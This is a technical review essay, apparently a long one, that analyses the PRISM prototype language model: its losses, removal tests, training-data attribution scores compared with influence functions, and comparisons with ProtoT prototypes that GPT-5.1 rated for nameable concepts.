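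In a small example, the hidden vector is (3, 4), $k = 2$, and the three prototypes are A = (0, 5), B = (2, 0) and C = (−1, 0). Their similarities to the hidden vector are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, so only A and B are kept. Their sum, weighted by similarity, is (1.2, 4), which leaves a residual of (1.8, 0). If the output matrix has the row (1, 0.5) for "help" and (−1, 1) for "bit", the two logits break down as follows.

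| Part | "help" | "bit" |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Prototype B | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Residual | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Logit | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so one cell of such a table means little on its own. For example, prototype A adds 2.0 to the logit of "help" but 4.0 to the logit of "bit", which makes "help" less likely relative to "bit".

Prototype B has a negative effect on "bit" even though its activation is positive, because signatures contain negative numbers. A resemblance can therefore count against a token. In *PRISM*, an earlier account of the design, Ley and Adebayo (2025) explain that they ruled out negative activations so that every explanation would take the form "this looks like that", never "this does not look like that".

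The cosine also ignores length. If 16 prototypes were each as long as the hidden vector and had a cosine of 0.9 with it, their weighted sum would overshoot it about thirteenfold, so prototypes that closely match the same text have to be short. Calling a PRISM prototype "close" to a training example therefore means only that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

### The case of "fixed with a little"

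Ley and colleagues examine one prediction in detail and describe four of its 16 active prototypes. The story so far ends "even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little", and the model gives high probabilities to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience".

| Prototype | Description | Tokens it supports |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | Idioms and set phrases | bit |
| P76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
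| P497 | Social support | help, love, patience |
| P884 | Less material kinds of repair | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |

"Bit" gets most of its score from P605, which fits the phrase "a little bit". "Help" depends mainly on P76 and P497, which together support the word both as a practical remedy and as something a friend gives. "Love" draws on P884 and P497. The training passages nearest to P884 are about care and love, effort, and creativity, which is consistent with its list of tokens.

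An ordinary model would have given the same five words without this detail. The breakdown shows that "bit" and "love" are likely for different reasons, one related to wording and the other to the moral of the story.

The published breakdown is incomplete, though. It combines the other twelve active prototypes and the residual in a single column, so a reader can't tell how much support comes from those prototypes and how much no prototype explains. "Glue", perhaps the most literal way to fix something broken, isn't among the tokens listed for any of the four named prototypes.

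### The four training losses

During training, PRISM minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{REC}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REC}} + \lambda_{R_1}\mathcal{L}_{R_1} + \lambda_{R_2}\mathcal{L}_{R_2}$$

With $N$ token positions in a batch and $K$ prototypes, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert^2$$

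$$\mathcal{L}_{R_1} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \max_t a_{t,i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{R_2} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \max_i a_{t,i}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, which raises the probability of the actual next token. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REC}}$ pulls the hidden vector and the weighted sum of its active prototypes towards each other, which shrinks the residual. $\mathcal{L}_{R_1}$ pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden vector in the batch, and $\mathcal{L}_{R_2}$ pulls each hidden vector towards its most similar prototype.

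The last two, the clustering losses, are based on the two penalties that Li and colleagues used for handwritten digits, but use cosine similarity instead of squared distance. Without them, the model would have what Ley and colleagues call a dictionary, a set of directions that rebuild hidden vectors well but may not resemble the hidden vector of any real text.

The clustering losses use the activation $a_{t,i}$, which is zero for any prototype outside the top $k$, so a prototype that makes no token's top 16 in a batch gets no pull from that batch. In the 2025 version, Ley and Adebayo used the plain cosine in both terms, so $\mathcal{L}_{R_1}$ would pull every prototype, used or unused.

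That version also had an optional trained scale on the similarities and an optional diversity loss, which penalised prototypes for pointing in similar directions. Ley and Adebayo report that the diversity loss gave the prototypes more distinct roles without harming prediction, but the larger runs in the 2026 paper don't use it. The 2025 account also reports a trial of the naive design, which has a separate weight for every pair of prototype and token. On TinyStories, the naive design took up to three times as long to reach the same perplexity.

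### Deleting the prototypes leaves the output unchanged

Equation 5 has a consequence that is easy to miss. The residual is by definition whatever the prototypes leave over, so adding it back restores the original hidden vector exactly:

$$W r_t + W \hat z_t = W(z_t - \hat z_t) + W \hat z_t = W z_t$$

The logits are therefore the same as those of an ordinary output layer. Someone could delete all the prototypes from a finished PRISM, multiply $z_t$ by $W$ directly, and get the same text. The 2025 account has the identity in a parenthesis, and in an appendix to the later paper Ley and colleagues write that the prediction "retains the dense backbone pathway". ("Dense" here means an ordinary model without prototypes.)

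In the example above, changing prototype A from (0, 5) to (0, 3) leaves its similarity at 0.8 but cuts its contribution to "help" from 2.0 to 1.2. The residual's contribution rises from 1.8 to 2.6, so the logit is still 5.0. Random prototypes would also satisfy equation 5, just with a larger residual, so the exact sum is no evidence that the prototypes are good.

Because the prototypes cancel out of the logits, a small change to one doesn't change the cross-entropy. The next-token loss therefore gives them no training signal, and only the other three losses train them. Treating the residual as a constant during training would change this, but neither account describes such a step. A prototype supports "rivers" and "lakes" because it points the same way as hidden vectors that already favour those words. Those vectors favour them because of the next-token loss, which trains the layers and the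 output matrix.

During training, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REC}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{R_2}$ change the hidden vectors as well as the prototypes, so the layers learn to produce vectors that a few prototypes can rebuild. If PRISM predicts worse than an ordinary model with the same layers, these losses must be the reason, because the output step itself doesn't make predictions worse.

The cancellation no longer occurs if someone edits a prototype's activation in a trained PRISM and holds the residual fixed. The logits then shift by exactly the change in activation times the prototype's signature. PRISM's suppression experiments depend on this.

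### The removal test

Ley and colleagues say that most of the prediction comes from the prototypes. Their main evidence is a test in which they split the hidden vector into a prototype part and a residual, then predicted the next token from each part alone. At standard settings, cross-entropy rises by 8.076 without the prototype part and by 0.636 without the residual.

Using only the prototypes raises perplexity from 3.5 to about 6.6, and the predictions are still usable. They become useless with the residual alone, where perplexity is about 11,000.

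This is good evidence that a few prototypes can rebuild most of what the output layer needs, but weaker evidence that the model uses prototypes to predict. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REC}}$ trains the residual to be small, so removing the dictionary part takes away most of the vector by design. The result is also almost the same when the model is trained without the clustering losses, although few of the learned directions then resemble real hidden vectors. In that version, removing the dictionary part raises the loss by 7.921, and removing the residual raises it by 0.610. The test therefore measures how well the sum of prototypes approximates the hidden vector, whether or not the individual prototypes mean anything.

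A stricter design would leave out the residual. Ley and colleagues call their models "residual PRISM", which suggests they considered another kind, but every variant with reported results keeps the residual. The 0.636 comes from a model trained with a residual throughout, so a model trained without one might lose less.

Li and colleagues' digit classifier was stricter in this sense. Its last layer received only the 15 distances to the prototypes, so it could not classify without them.

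Some newer language models apply a similar restriction inside the network. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the ParityTransformer, which restricts the input to every feed-forward block. The model compares the incoming vector with a very large set of fixed directions, keeps the few best matches, and passes the feed-forward block only a vector rebuilt from those matches. Attention comes before this step and still uses the full vectors.

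A formula computes each direction in the ParityTransformer from its index number, which saves the memory that a trained set would need. The directions aren't prototypes, because they aren't tied to training examples. But the features take part in the computation in a way that PRISM's prototypes don't, since deleting them would leave the feed-forward blocks with no input.

The restriction makes training less efficient. The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer needed 20 billion training tokens to reach about the same loss as an ordinary transformer trained on 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times the resources overall for the same ability. PRISM avoids a similar penalty largely because its residual doesn't restrict what passes through.

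### What the clustering losses change

The case for PRISM's prototypes therefore depends on how the extra losses affect the model. In experiments on TinyStories, Ley and colleagues varied the clustering strength, the number of active prototypes and the total number of prototypes, and measured two things besides the loss.

Prototype coverage is each prototype's highest similarity to any hidden vector in a long run of validation text, averaged over all prototypes. It would be 1 if every prototype pointed in exactly the same direction as the hidden vector of some token in that text.

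Weighted rank measures how specific the active prototypes are. For each prediction, Ley and colleagues find the correct token's rank in each active prototype's signature, then average these ranks, giving more weight to prototypes that contribute more to that token. Lower is better, and a weighted rank of 1 would mean that the correct token ranks first in the signature of every prototype that contributes to it.

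| Setting | Loss | Coverage | Loss increase without residual | Weighted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (1,024 prototypes, 16 active) | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 0.636 | 15.4 |
| No clustering | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 0.610 | 61.6 |
| Mild clustering | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 0.610 | 12.8 |
| Strong clustering | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 0.726 | 11.7 |
| 8 active | 1.2528 | 0.989 | 0.951 | 5.3 |
| 32 active | 1.2502 | 0.985 | 0.364 | 44.3 |
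| 64 active | 1.2462 | 0.987 | 0.196 | 43.1 |
| 512 prototypes | 1.2491 | 0.994 | 0.645 | 12.1 |
| 4,096 prototypes | 1.2523 | 0.823 | 0.569 | 8.1 |

On these stories, adding standard clustering raises the loss from 1.2435 to 1.2513, which makes perplexity less than 1% worse. Weighted rank improves from 61.6 to 15.4, and coverage improves from 0.179 to 0.987.

The rise in coverage mainly shows that the training worked, because $\mathcal{L}_{R_1}$ optimises almost exactly this quantity. A prototype also needs only one close match to score well, so its other neighbours may have nothing in common even when coverage is high. Weighted rank is better evidence, since no loss targets it directly. It shows that a prototype's signature puts the right token near the top, but not that a person could name the prototype.

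Mild clustering gives a slightly better rank than standard clustering, with a smaller tradeoff, and strong clustering gives a better rank still. The order of these three means little, because there were no repeated runs to show how much the numbers vary by chance. All three are much further from 61.6 than from each other.

Activating fewer prototypes makes them sharper but leaves more of the prediction to the part nobody can read. With 8 active, the weighted rank is 5.3, the best in the table, but the prototypes alone have 2.6 times the full model's perplexity. With 64 active, the prototypes alone have only 1.2 times the full model's perplexity, but the weighted rank worsens to 43.1.

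More prototypes also help. With 4,096, the rank falls to 8.1, although coverage drops to 0.823. Some of the 4,096 may never reach any token's top 16. They would then count as zero in the average, and the losses would not update them. If the prototypes in use had the usual coverage of about 0.98, roughly one in six would have to be unused to give 0.823.

One sentence from the validation stories is about a big, yummy cake for a best friend's birthday. Without clustering, the prototype that contributes most has "tiger", "gorilla", "child", "cat" and "dancer" at the top of its signature, and the weighted rank is 198. With standard clustering, the top tokens include "cake", "pastry", "batter" and "dessert", and the rank is 6.

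The other sentence introduces a dragon that is "very big and strong". With 8 active prototypes, the main one favours "dragon", "knight", "king" and "sword", and the rank is 6.7. But at the standard settings, the main prototype favours "story", "bird", "and", "new" and "cat", and the rank is 360.2. Increasing the number of prototypes to 4,096 lowers the rank only to 46.2. An average of 15.4 can therefore include predictions whose prototypes explain very little.

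### Adding prototypes to a finished model

Ley and colleagues tested whether prototypes could be added to an already trained model, which would leave little reason to train PRISM from scratch. They froze the layers of an ordinary TinyStories model and trained a new output matrix and 1,024 prototypes. Some runs also included a small adapter that could adjust the final hidden vector. The table compares a PRISM trained from scratch with the frozen-model runs that used clustering losses. Prototype share is the fraction of the positive support for the correct token that comes from prototypes, and closeness is the average similarity between a hidden vector and its nearest prototype.

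| Model | Loss | Prototype share | Coverage | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, no adapter | 1.227 | 0.683 | 0.358 | 0.271 |
| Finished model, adapter | 1.248 | 0.671 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Finished model, adapter, only $\mathcal{L}_{R_1}$ for clustering | 1.249 | 0.722 | 0.473 | 0.264 |
| PRISM from scratch | 1.251 | 0.941 | 0.987 | 0.869 |

The added prototypes supply about 60 to 72% of the positive support for the correct token in all the runs, compared with 94% in PRISM. (The paper also gives a "residual share" of 0.147 for what appears to be the same PRISM model. That figure must come from a different calculation, since 0.94 and 0.147 add up to more than 1.) Coverage is at or below 0.473 in every run on the finished model.

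Ley and colleagues conclude that clean prototypes emerge when the layers and the prototypes train together, and the closeness figures support this. A frozen model's hidden vectors can't move towards the prototypes, and 1,024 prototype directions may be too few to lie near all of those vectors.

The coverage figures are harder to explain this way. A prototype can reach a coverage of 1 by pointing along any one hidden vector, without any change to the layers. Yet without an adapter, the clustering losses raised coverage only from 0.338 to 0.358. The reconstruction loss may have held the prototypes back, or many prototypes may have started so far from the hidden vectors that they never entered a top 16 and so were never pulled closer. Ley and colleagues started all prototypes from random numbers, and starting them from clusters of the finished model's own hidden vectors might have worked much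 better. They also didn't try training the whole finished model further with all four losses, so the experiment doesn't show that PRISM has to start from scratch.

Other measurements do show that joint training changes the layers. Ley and colleagues sampled pairs of tokens and checked whether each pair shared any active prototype. In PRISM, 26.8% of pairs share none, compared with 6.6% for the dictionary trained without clustering. That is a clear improvement, but about 78% of pairs would share none if each token used 16 of the 1,024 prototypes at random. Some of PRISM's prototypes must therefore be active on a large fraction of all tokens, which makes them unlikely to have narrow roles.

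They also checked whether tokens with similar final hidden vectors share prototypes more often than random pairs do. In PRISM, they share them 1.365 times as often. This is almost the highest possible ratio, because 73.2% of random pairs already share a prototype, and 1.365 times that is 99.9%. The dictionary's ratio is 1.006, so its similar hidden vectors are hardly more likely to share a prototype than random ones. Some of PRISM's result follows from its design, since the model picks prototypes by their direction and so tends to pick the same ones for vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

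Tokens that will share a prototype start to have similar hidden vectors before the output. Ley and colleagues tested how well the similarity between two tokens' hidden vectors in a late layer predicts whether the tokens will share a prototype at the output, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PRISM's score rises from 0.718 at layer 10 of 12 to 0.939 at the output. The ordinary model's score rises from 0.296 to 0.597, although the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because the test uses the prototypes that PRISM activated.

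The SAE test that raised the ordinary model's loss by 0.470 raised it by only 0.262 for PRISM and 0.332 for the dictionary model, using SAEs of the same design. The relative reconstruction errors were 0.038 for PRISM, 0.063 for the dictionary and 0.351 for the ordinary model. PRISM's hidden vectors are therefore easier to split into a few features, even with a method that doesn't use its prototypes. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model also appears in the dictionary, so it comes mainly from the reconstruction loss and only partly from clustering.

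In the removal test, PRISM's loss rises by 0.636 when its prototypes replace the hidden vector, more than twice the rise with an SAE. Ley and colleagues don't report how large the SAEs were, so the SAEs may have done better because they had more features than PRISM has prototypes. Unlike SAE features, prototypes also have to stay close to real examples, so some loss of precision would be unsurprising.

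### Prototypes inside the layers

This split explains only the last step of the model. In "fixed with a little", it shows that P884 supports "love", but not how the layers produced a hidden vector that resembles P884. The cause could be the word "breaks", the word "fixed" or the lesson the story is teaching Timmy. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM exposes only the final interface of the computation. Their method for tracing a prediction to training text has the same limit, because its scores measure only the influence that passes through the output prototypes.

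Ley and colleagues propose, but haven't built, a deeper PRISM with prototypes inside the transformer's blocks. Traces of prototype structure at layer 10 encouraged them to suggest it. With such a model, a reader could ask which earlier prototypes made P884 active. Researchers could measure how strongly a small change in one prototype's activation affects a later one, or replace an activation with its value from another text and see which later prototypes' activations change.

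The exact residual would be a bigger problem in an inner layer than at the output. If an inner layer added back everything its prototypes missed, the next layer would receive the same vector as before and could use any part of it. A map of links between prototypes would then omit whatever passed through the residual, and even a small residual could carry information that a later layer amplifies. Without the residual, later layers would have to work only from the prototypes, as the ParityTransformer's feed-forward blocks work only from the features they receive, but the model would probably lose some of the accuracy and training efficiency that the residual now preserves.

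## Tracing a prediction to training text through prototypes

In the story about things that can be "fixed with a little", PRISM connects the word "love" to prototype P884, and P884 to training passages about care, effort and creativity. These connections don't establish that the model predicts "love" because it trained on those passages. A direct test would delete the passages, train the model again and check whether "love" becomes less likely. Researchers call this problem training data attribution, and the direct test is rarely practical on large models. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on a software library for attribution, estimates that dividing credit exactly among $n$ training examples would take $2^n$ training runs, one for each possible subset.

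### Influence functions

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of deleting an example without retraining. Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Deleting example $i$ moves that minimum slightly, and the influence score estimates what the move does to a prediction:

$$\mathcal{I}(i) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

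Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the example's loss, which lists how strongly the loss responds to each parameter, and $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the prediction being traced. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Deleting the example should raise the loss on the prediction by about $\mathcal{I}(i)/n$, so an example with a large positive score made the output more likely.

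The inverse is there because parameters move furthest in the directions where the rest of the data resists least. It also makes the score fragile. Take a model with two parameters, curvatures of 1 and 0.001, and gradients of (1, 1) for both the example and the prediction. The score is 1/1 + 1/0.001, or 1,001, nearly all of it from the flat direction. If an approximation puts the small curvature at 0.0012, the error is only 0.02% of the largest curvature, but the score falls by 17%. In general, for an approximate Hessian $\tilde H$,

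$$\frac{\lVert H^{-1}g - \tilde H^{-1}g\rVert}{\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert} \lesssim \kappa(H)\,\frac{\lVert \tilde H - H\rVert}{\lVert H\rVert}$$

where the condition number $\kappa(H)$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, 1,000 in this example. Ley and colleagues conclude that the root of the problem is the shape of the model's loss and not the choice of approximation.

The Hessian has to be approximated, though, because for a model with 124 million parameters it has about 15 quadrillion entries. It may also have no inverse, because the loss can be completely flat in some directions. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) describes the usual fix, which is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. EK-FAC,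 a widely used method, also ignores curvature between layers and builds each layer's part from two much smaller matrices. The gradients are still hard to store, because a single training example's gradient takes up 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The theory also assumes that training reached the minimum of a convex loss, which isn't true of language models. Ley and colleagues cite earlier findings that influence scores can disagree with the results of actual retraining, and that they vary with a network's depth, its width and the order of the data.

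### From all parameters to a few prototypes

Ley and colleagues shrink the problem by freezing the layers and the output matrix and considering only changes to the prototypes. In the standard TinyStories model, this leaves 786,432 of about 124 million parameters. For the prediction being traced, they also hold the residual fixed, because it would otherwise cancel every change to a prototype.

Most of the remaining gradient is zero anyway. At training position $s$, where the next token was $y_s$, the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to prototype $i$ is

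$$\nabla_{p_i} L_s = a_{s,i}\,e_s, \qquad e_s = W^\top \pi_s - W_{y_s} \tag{6}$$

Here $\pi_s$ holds the probabilities that the prototypes alone would give, and $W_{y_s}$ is the output matrix's row for the actual next token. The vector $e_s$ is a prediction error, which points away from the actual token and towards the tokens to which the prototypes gave high probability. A prototype that isn't active has $a_{s,i} = 0$ and contributes nothing. The cache therefore needs only the indices and activations of the active prototypes, the next token and a compact summary of $\pi_s$. The clustering losses add a few more terms, which need similar records.

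To trace a prediction, the method computes its gradient and multiplies it once by the inverse curvature, which gives a vector $u_i$ for each prototype. The next-token part of the score for training position $s$ is the sum of $a_{s,i}\,(u_i \cdot e_s)$ over that position's active prototypes. The model doesn't have to process the training text again.

The fastest version replaces the curvature with a single number $D_i$ per prototype. Substituting this into the formula splits the score into two factors:

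$$\text{score}(s, q) = (e_s \cdot e_q)\sum_i \frac{a_{s,i}\,a_{q,i}}{D_i} \tag{7}$$

A training passage scores highly if it activates the same prototypes as the current text and the prediction errors point the same way, usually because the next tokens are alike. For example, suppose the two positions share one active prototype, with activations of 0.9 and 0.8 and a $D_i$ of 2. If the product of their errors is 3, the score is 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 / 2 = 1.08. A training position that shares no active prototype with the current one scores exactly zero, regardless of how training on it changed the layers. In the TinyStories model with 1,024 prototypes, about a quarter of random pairs would score zero for this reason.

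The score also departs from the influence formula, in which $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss that trained the parameters. Ley and colleagues include the next-token loss so that the identity of the training token counts, although that loss, as the PRISM papers describe it, gives the prototypes no training signal. They also leave out the reconstruction loss, which did train the prototypes. The score therefore does not estimate what deleting a passage would do, even to the prototypes alone, and they fairly call it an "influence-style quantity".

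### How prototypes share curvature

Using one number per prototype makes sense only if the prototypes have little effect on one another's curvature. Two theorems in the PRISM paper concern this condition. Both assume that a small change to the prototypes does not affect any token's active set or the "winners" of the clustering losses, which are the token nearest to each prototype and the prototype nearest to each token. In the reconstruction loss, they also treat the activations as constants.

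Theorem 4.1 gives the Hessian of the reconstruction and clustering losses together. It is a grid of blocks, one for each pair of prototypes $k$ and $l$:

$$H_{kl} = \eta\, c_{kl}\, I \ \text{ if } k \ne l, \qquad H_{kk} = \eta\, c_{kk}\, I + B_k, \qquad \text{where } \ c_{kl} = \sum_t a_{t,k}\, a_{t,l}$$

$$B_k = \frac{A_k}{\lVert p_k\rVert^2}\big(I - \hat p_k \hat p_k^\top\big) + \frac{\delta_k \hat p_k^\top + \hat p_k \delta_k^\top}{\lVert p_k\rVert^2}$$

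The co-usage $c_{kl}$ is large when prototypes $k$ and $l$ are often active together, and the matrix $G_A$ holds these values for all pairs. The constant $\eta$ sets the scale, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In each term $B_k$, $\hat p_k$ is prototype $k$ scaled to length 1, $A_k$ is a weighted sum of the activations of the tokens that the clustering losses assign to that prototype, and $\delta_k$ measures how far those tokens point away from it. Each $B_k$ involves only one prototype, so two prototypes share curvature only if some token activates both.

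Theorem 4.2 simplifies each $B_k$ to a single stiffness, $D_k = A_k/\lVert p_k\rVert^2$, and compares it with the coupling between prototypes. With the stiffnesses on the diagonal of a matrix $D$,

$$M = \eta\, D^{-1/2} G_A D^{-1/2}, \qquad \kappa\big(D^{-1/2}(D + \eta G_A)D^{-1/2}\big) = \kappa(I + M) \le 1 + \lambda_{\max}(M)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(M)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. When stiffness outweighs coupling, the condition number of the rescaled matrix is close to 1, and an approximate inverse does little harm. This result needs every $D_k$ to be positive, so it excludes prototypes that no token supports. It also describes a tidier matrix than the one in Theorem 4.1. Cosine similarity ignores a prototype's length, so the clustering losses don't resist changes in length, but $D_k$ resists changes in every direction equally.

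On TinyStories models with 4,096 prototypes, clustering changed the coupling in the expected direction. The best-connected 5% of prototypes (about 205) accounted for 94.6% of the co-usage without clustering and still accounted for 65.1% with strong clustering. Ley and colleagues also report that the condition number of $M$ fell from about 62 million to 456. This is weaker support than it looks because the theorem's bound depends on the largest eigenvalue of $M$, not its condition number, although the leading eigenvalues also fell. With no clustering, every $D_k$ would be zero and $M$ would be undefined, so the figure of 62 million must rely on some substitute for $D$.

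### What the cache saves

Ley and colleagues tested the scores on a 124-million-parameter TinyStories model with five query contexts. They scored four to eight target tokens in each context and combined the token scores into a ranking of training sequences. The cached score with one number per prototype kept roughly 80% of the sequences that the full prototype calculation placed in its top 5%, while a random ranking would keep 5%. This comparison measures agreement with PRISM's own slower score.

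On the same 20 GB graphics card, the cached version answered a query 470 times faster than EK-FAC, while the uncached version was only about twice as fast. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from processing the training text in advance, and little comes from restricting the calculation to prototypes. Building the cache requires a pass over that text, which probably takes about as long as one uncached query. If so, the overall speed-up would be about 10 times for five queries and 140 times for a hundred.

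Ordinary models can have caches too. Ley and colleagues compared PRISM's cache with one of equal size made from randomly compressed EK-FAC gradients, and PRISM's kept more of the ranking. Heo and colleagues have since published a stronger competitor, which selects the most informative directions of each gradient and stores one bit for each. On GPT-2, it predicted retraining results better with 96 KB per example than rival compression methods did with 16 times the storage. By a rough count, a PRISM record with 16 active prototypes needs at least 66 bytes per token, or 68 KB for a passage of 1,024 tokens, even without the summary of $\pi_s$. The two caches are similar in size, but the one-bit method needs no special architecture and has run on models of up to 32 billion parameters. A direct comparison would be useful. *GRASP* (2026), another paper on scalable attribution, argues that such comparisons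 should consider both the resources needed to build and store a cache and how well its scores match real retraining.

### Resemblance and cause

The case for PRISM mixes the claim that the retrieved passages resemble the current text, as the model represents it, with the claim that those passages caused the prediction. The clustering losses and the high similarities they produce support the first claim, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

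Ley and Adebayo (2025) ask which training samples a model is "relying on" and offer an answer in a single forward pass. They list in advance the training tokens nearest to each prototype, then weight the lists by the prototypes' activations. This measures only resemblance. The same procedure could find close matches in text the model never trained on, which could not have caused the prediction. For a given input, it also returns the same passages whether the predicted token is "glue" or "love", because the calculation doesn't use the predicted token. Ley and Adebayo note that the similarity of the nearest passages levels off after a scan of about 1% of the training data. Good examples are therefore quick to find, but a list from such a scan leaves out possible causes in the other 99% of the data.

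The later score does take the predicted token into account, and its rankings overlap substantially with those of EK-FAC. Ley and colleagues treat EK-FAC as a reference, "not as ground truth", so the value of this overlap depends on how well EK-FAC itself predicts the results of retraining. Heo and colleagues found that on GPT-2, methods that agreed more with EK-FAC also predicted those results better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for agreement near the top of the ranking and 0.84 for agreement across the whole ranking. But most of those methods were compressed versions of the same kind of gradient calculation, so the link may not extend to a score that ignores the layers.

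EK-FAC did less well in a test where the true sources were known. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that stated them. EK-FAC recovered 70% of the sources when one document stated each fact and 45% when fifty did. Comparing final hidden vectors, the basis of PRISM's retrieval, worked poorly in every setting. Yu and colleagues didn't test PRISM itself, which might do better because it trains its vectors to cluster and compares them token by token, whereas this baseline used only the last token of each text.

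Yu and colleagues found a weakness that should also affect PRISM, because it follows from equation 6. The error $e_s$ shrinks in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the actual next token. If the prototypes already predict a training passage's key word with 99% confidence, the passage gets almost no score, even if the model learned the fact from it. When Yu and colleagues removed this factor from an ordinary attribution method, one true source rose from rank 582 out of 1,000 to first place. PRISM could adopt the same correction.

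Ley and colleagues leave retraining tests to future work. They argue that retraining is not the only ground truth, because one can also ask which components of a finished model a training example and a prediction share. That question is reasonable, and their score suits it better than the question of whether the example caused the prediction. Retraining would also change the layers, which determine which prototypes become active. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a retraining test of PRISM's scores.

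Such a test should be feasible on a model this small. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports one on four generated texts. The researchers removed the 20, 50 or 100 training samples with the highest scores, retrained from scratch and measured the loss on each text. Another option is to plant text in the training data, which makes the correct source known in advance. *DataDignity* (2026) introduces 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles for this purpose, along with decoys on the same topics, so that resemblance alone isn't enough to find the source.

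Removing whole neighbourhoods might be more informative than removing single passages. If fifty passages teach the model the same thing, deleting one changes almost nothing, and adding up the fifty individual estimates would miss the effect of deleting them all. Riedl (2026, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*) found scores for individual documents too noisy on a 7-billion-parameter model and grouped the documents by topic and format instead. Making the model unlearn a high-scoring topic then lowered its performance on the matching benchmark more than making it unlearn random text from within topics. PRISM's prototypes already provide groups that researchers could test this way.

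Some outputs may have no individual training example as their cause. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, trained image generators on between 256 and 162,770 pictures and found that outputs depended less on particular pictures as the training set grew. Whether language models behave the same way is an open question, but PRISM would produce a ranked list of passages either way.

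## Do the prototypes stand for nameable concepts?

A PRISM prototype comes with clues to its role in the tokens it favours and the training passages near it. A ProtoT prototype has neither, so people have to work out its role from the text that activates it. In their plain-language summary for ICML, Yordanov and colleagues write that ProtoT's prototypes "naturally come to represent nameable ideas" during training. They have tested this claim more thoroughly than Ley and colleagues have tested the names of PRISM's prototypes.

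### How GPT-5.1 scored the prototypes

Yordanov and colleagues ran the largest ProtoT on web text held back from training and recorded how much of each token the write gate sent to each prototype. For each prototype, they added up these weights within each passage and took the ten passages with the highest totals. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 these passages and the tokens in each that activated the prototype most.

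GPT-5.1 then named the main theme, explained its choice and gave three scores from 1 to 10. Coverage is the number of passages, out of ten, that contain the main theme. The number of themes is how many unrelated themes appear. Disentanglement is an overall grade for how cleanly the main theme stands out. A grade of 1 or 2 means nothing recurs, 5 or 6 means a noticeable theme with some noise, and 9 or 10 means nearly all the passages share a core trait.

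Ranking passages by the total weight their tokens send to a prototype favours words that recur. If twenty tokens in a passage each send 20% of their weight, the total is 4. If three tokens each send 90% and the rest send nothing, the total is only 2.7. A prototype that responds strongly to a rare word may therefore look like one that responds mildly to a common word.

### Three names checked against their passages

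Prototype 14 in layer 9 is one of the prototypes that clearly match a nameable concept. GPT-5.1 described its theme as expressions for historical periods, date ranges and years. It gave the prototype a disentanglement score of 9 and full coverage, and counted two themes. The strongest tokens include "during late 19th early 20th" and "from july 4, 1941 to". The passages have little else in common. Their subjects include a French sculptor, the rainy season in the Gambia and the extinction of the dodo.

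Even so, a name based on prepositions would fit just as well, because all ten sets of tokens contain one, such as "during", "from", "in" or "of". In the passage about the US presidential election of 1792, the strongest tokens are "presidential in the states first in", which include no date, but GPT-5.1 still counted the passage. The prototype may respond to dates, to the prepositions that introduce them, or to prepositions in historical writing generally. To find out, someone would have to check its response to "in the kitchen" and to "1939" without a preposition.

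Prototype 7 in layer 5 scored poorly, with 4 for disentanglement, 4 for coverage and seven themes. GPT-5.1 described its main theme as "educational or expository texts presenting facts, questions, or explanations". The text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for being educational, so this name would fit almost any ten passages. A narrower name was possible, because the strongest tokens in four of the passages refer to academics, as in "professor fisher" and "researcher jennifer blake". GPT-5.1 listed named professionals only as a secondary theme.

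The score for prototype 27 in layer 1 is harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 gave it a 6, with coverage of 9, for descriptions of risks and problems. That label fits the passages about drought, earthquakes and opioid addiction, but not the one about a ring that may have inspired Tolkien. The strongest tokens include "are exposed", "might have", "tends to", "has witnessed" and "will be", which suggests a grammatical role instead. The prototype may respond to verb phrases, and the theme of problems may appear because web pages often open by stating one.

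### ProtoT against other ways of finding features

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Yordanov and colleagues compared the prototypes only with the attention heads of the LLaMA model they had trained alongside ProtoT. The later version adds comparisons with SAE features and with a baseline of random passages, which shows how readily GPT-5.1 finds themes where there are none.

| What GPT-5.1 scored | Mean disentanglement | Margin over random passages |
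|---|---|---|
| ProtoT prototypes | 6.52 | 3.32 |
| SAE features, higher-scoring selection | 5.91 | 2.71 |
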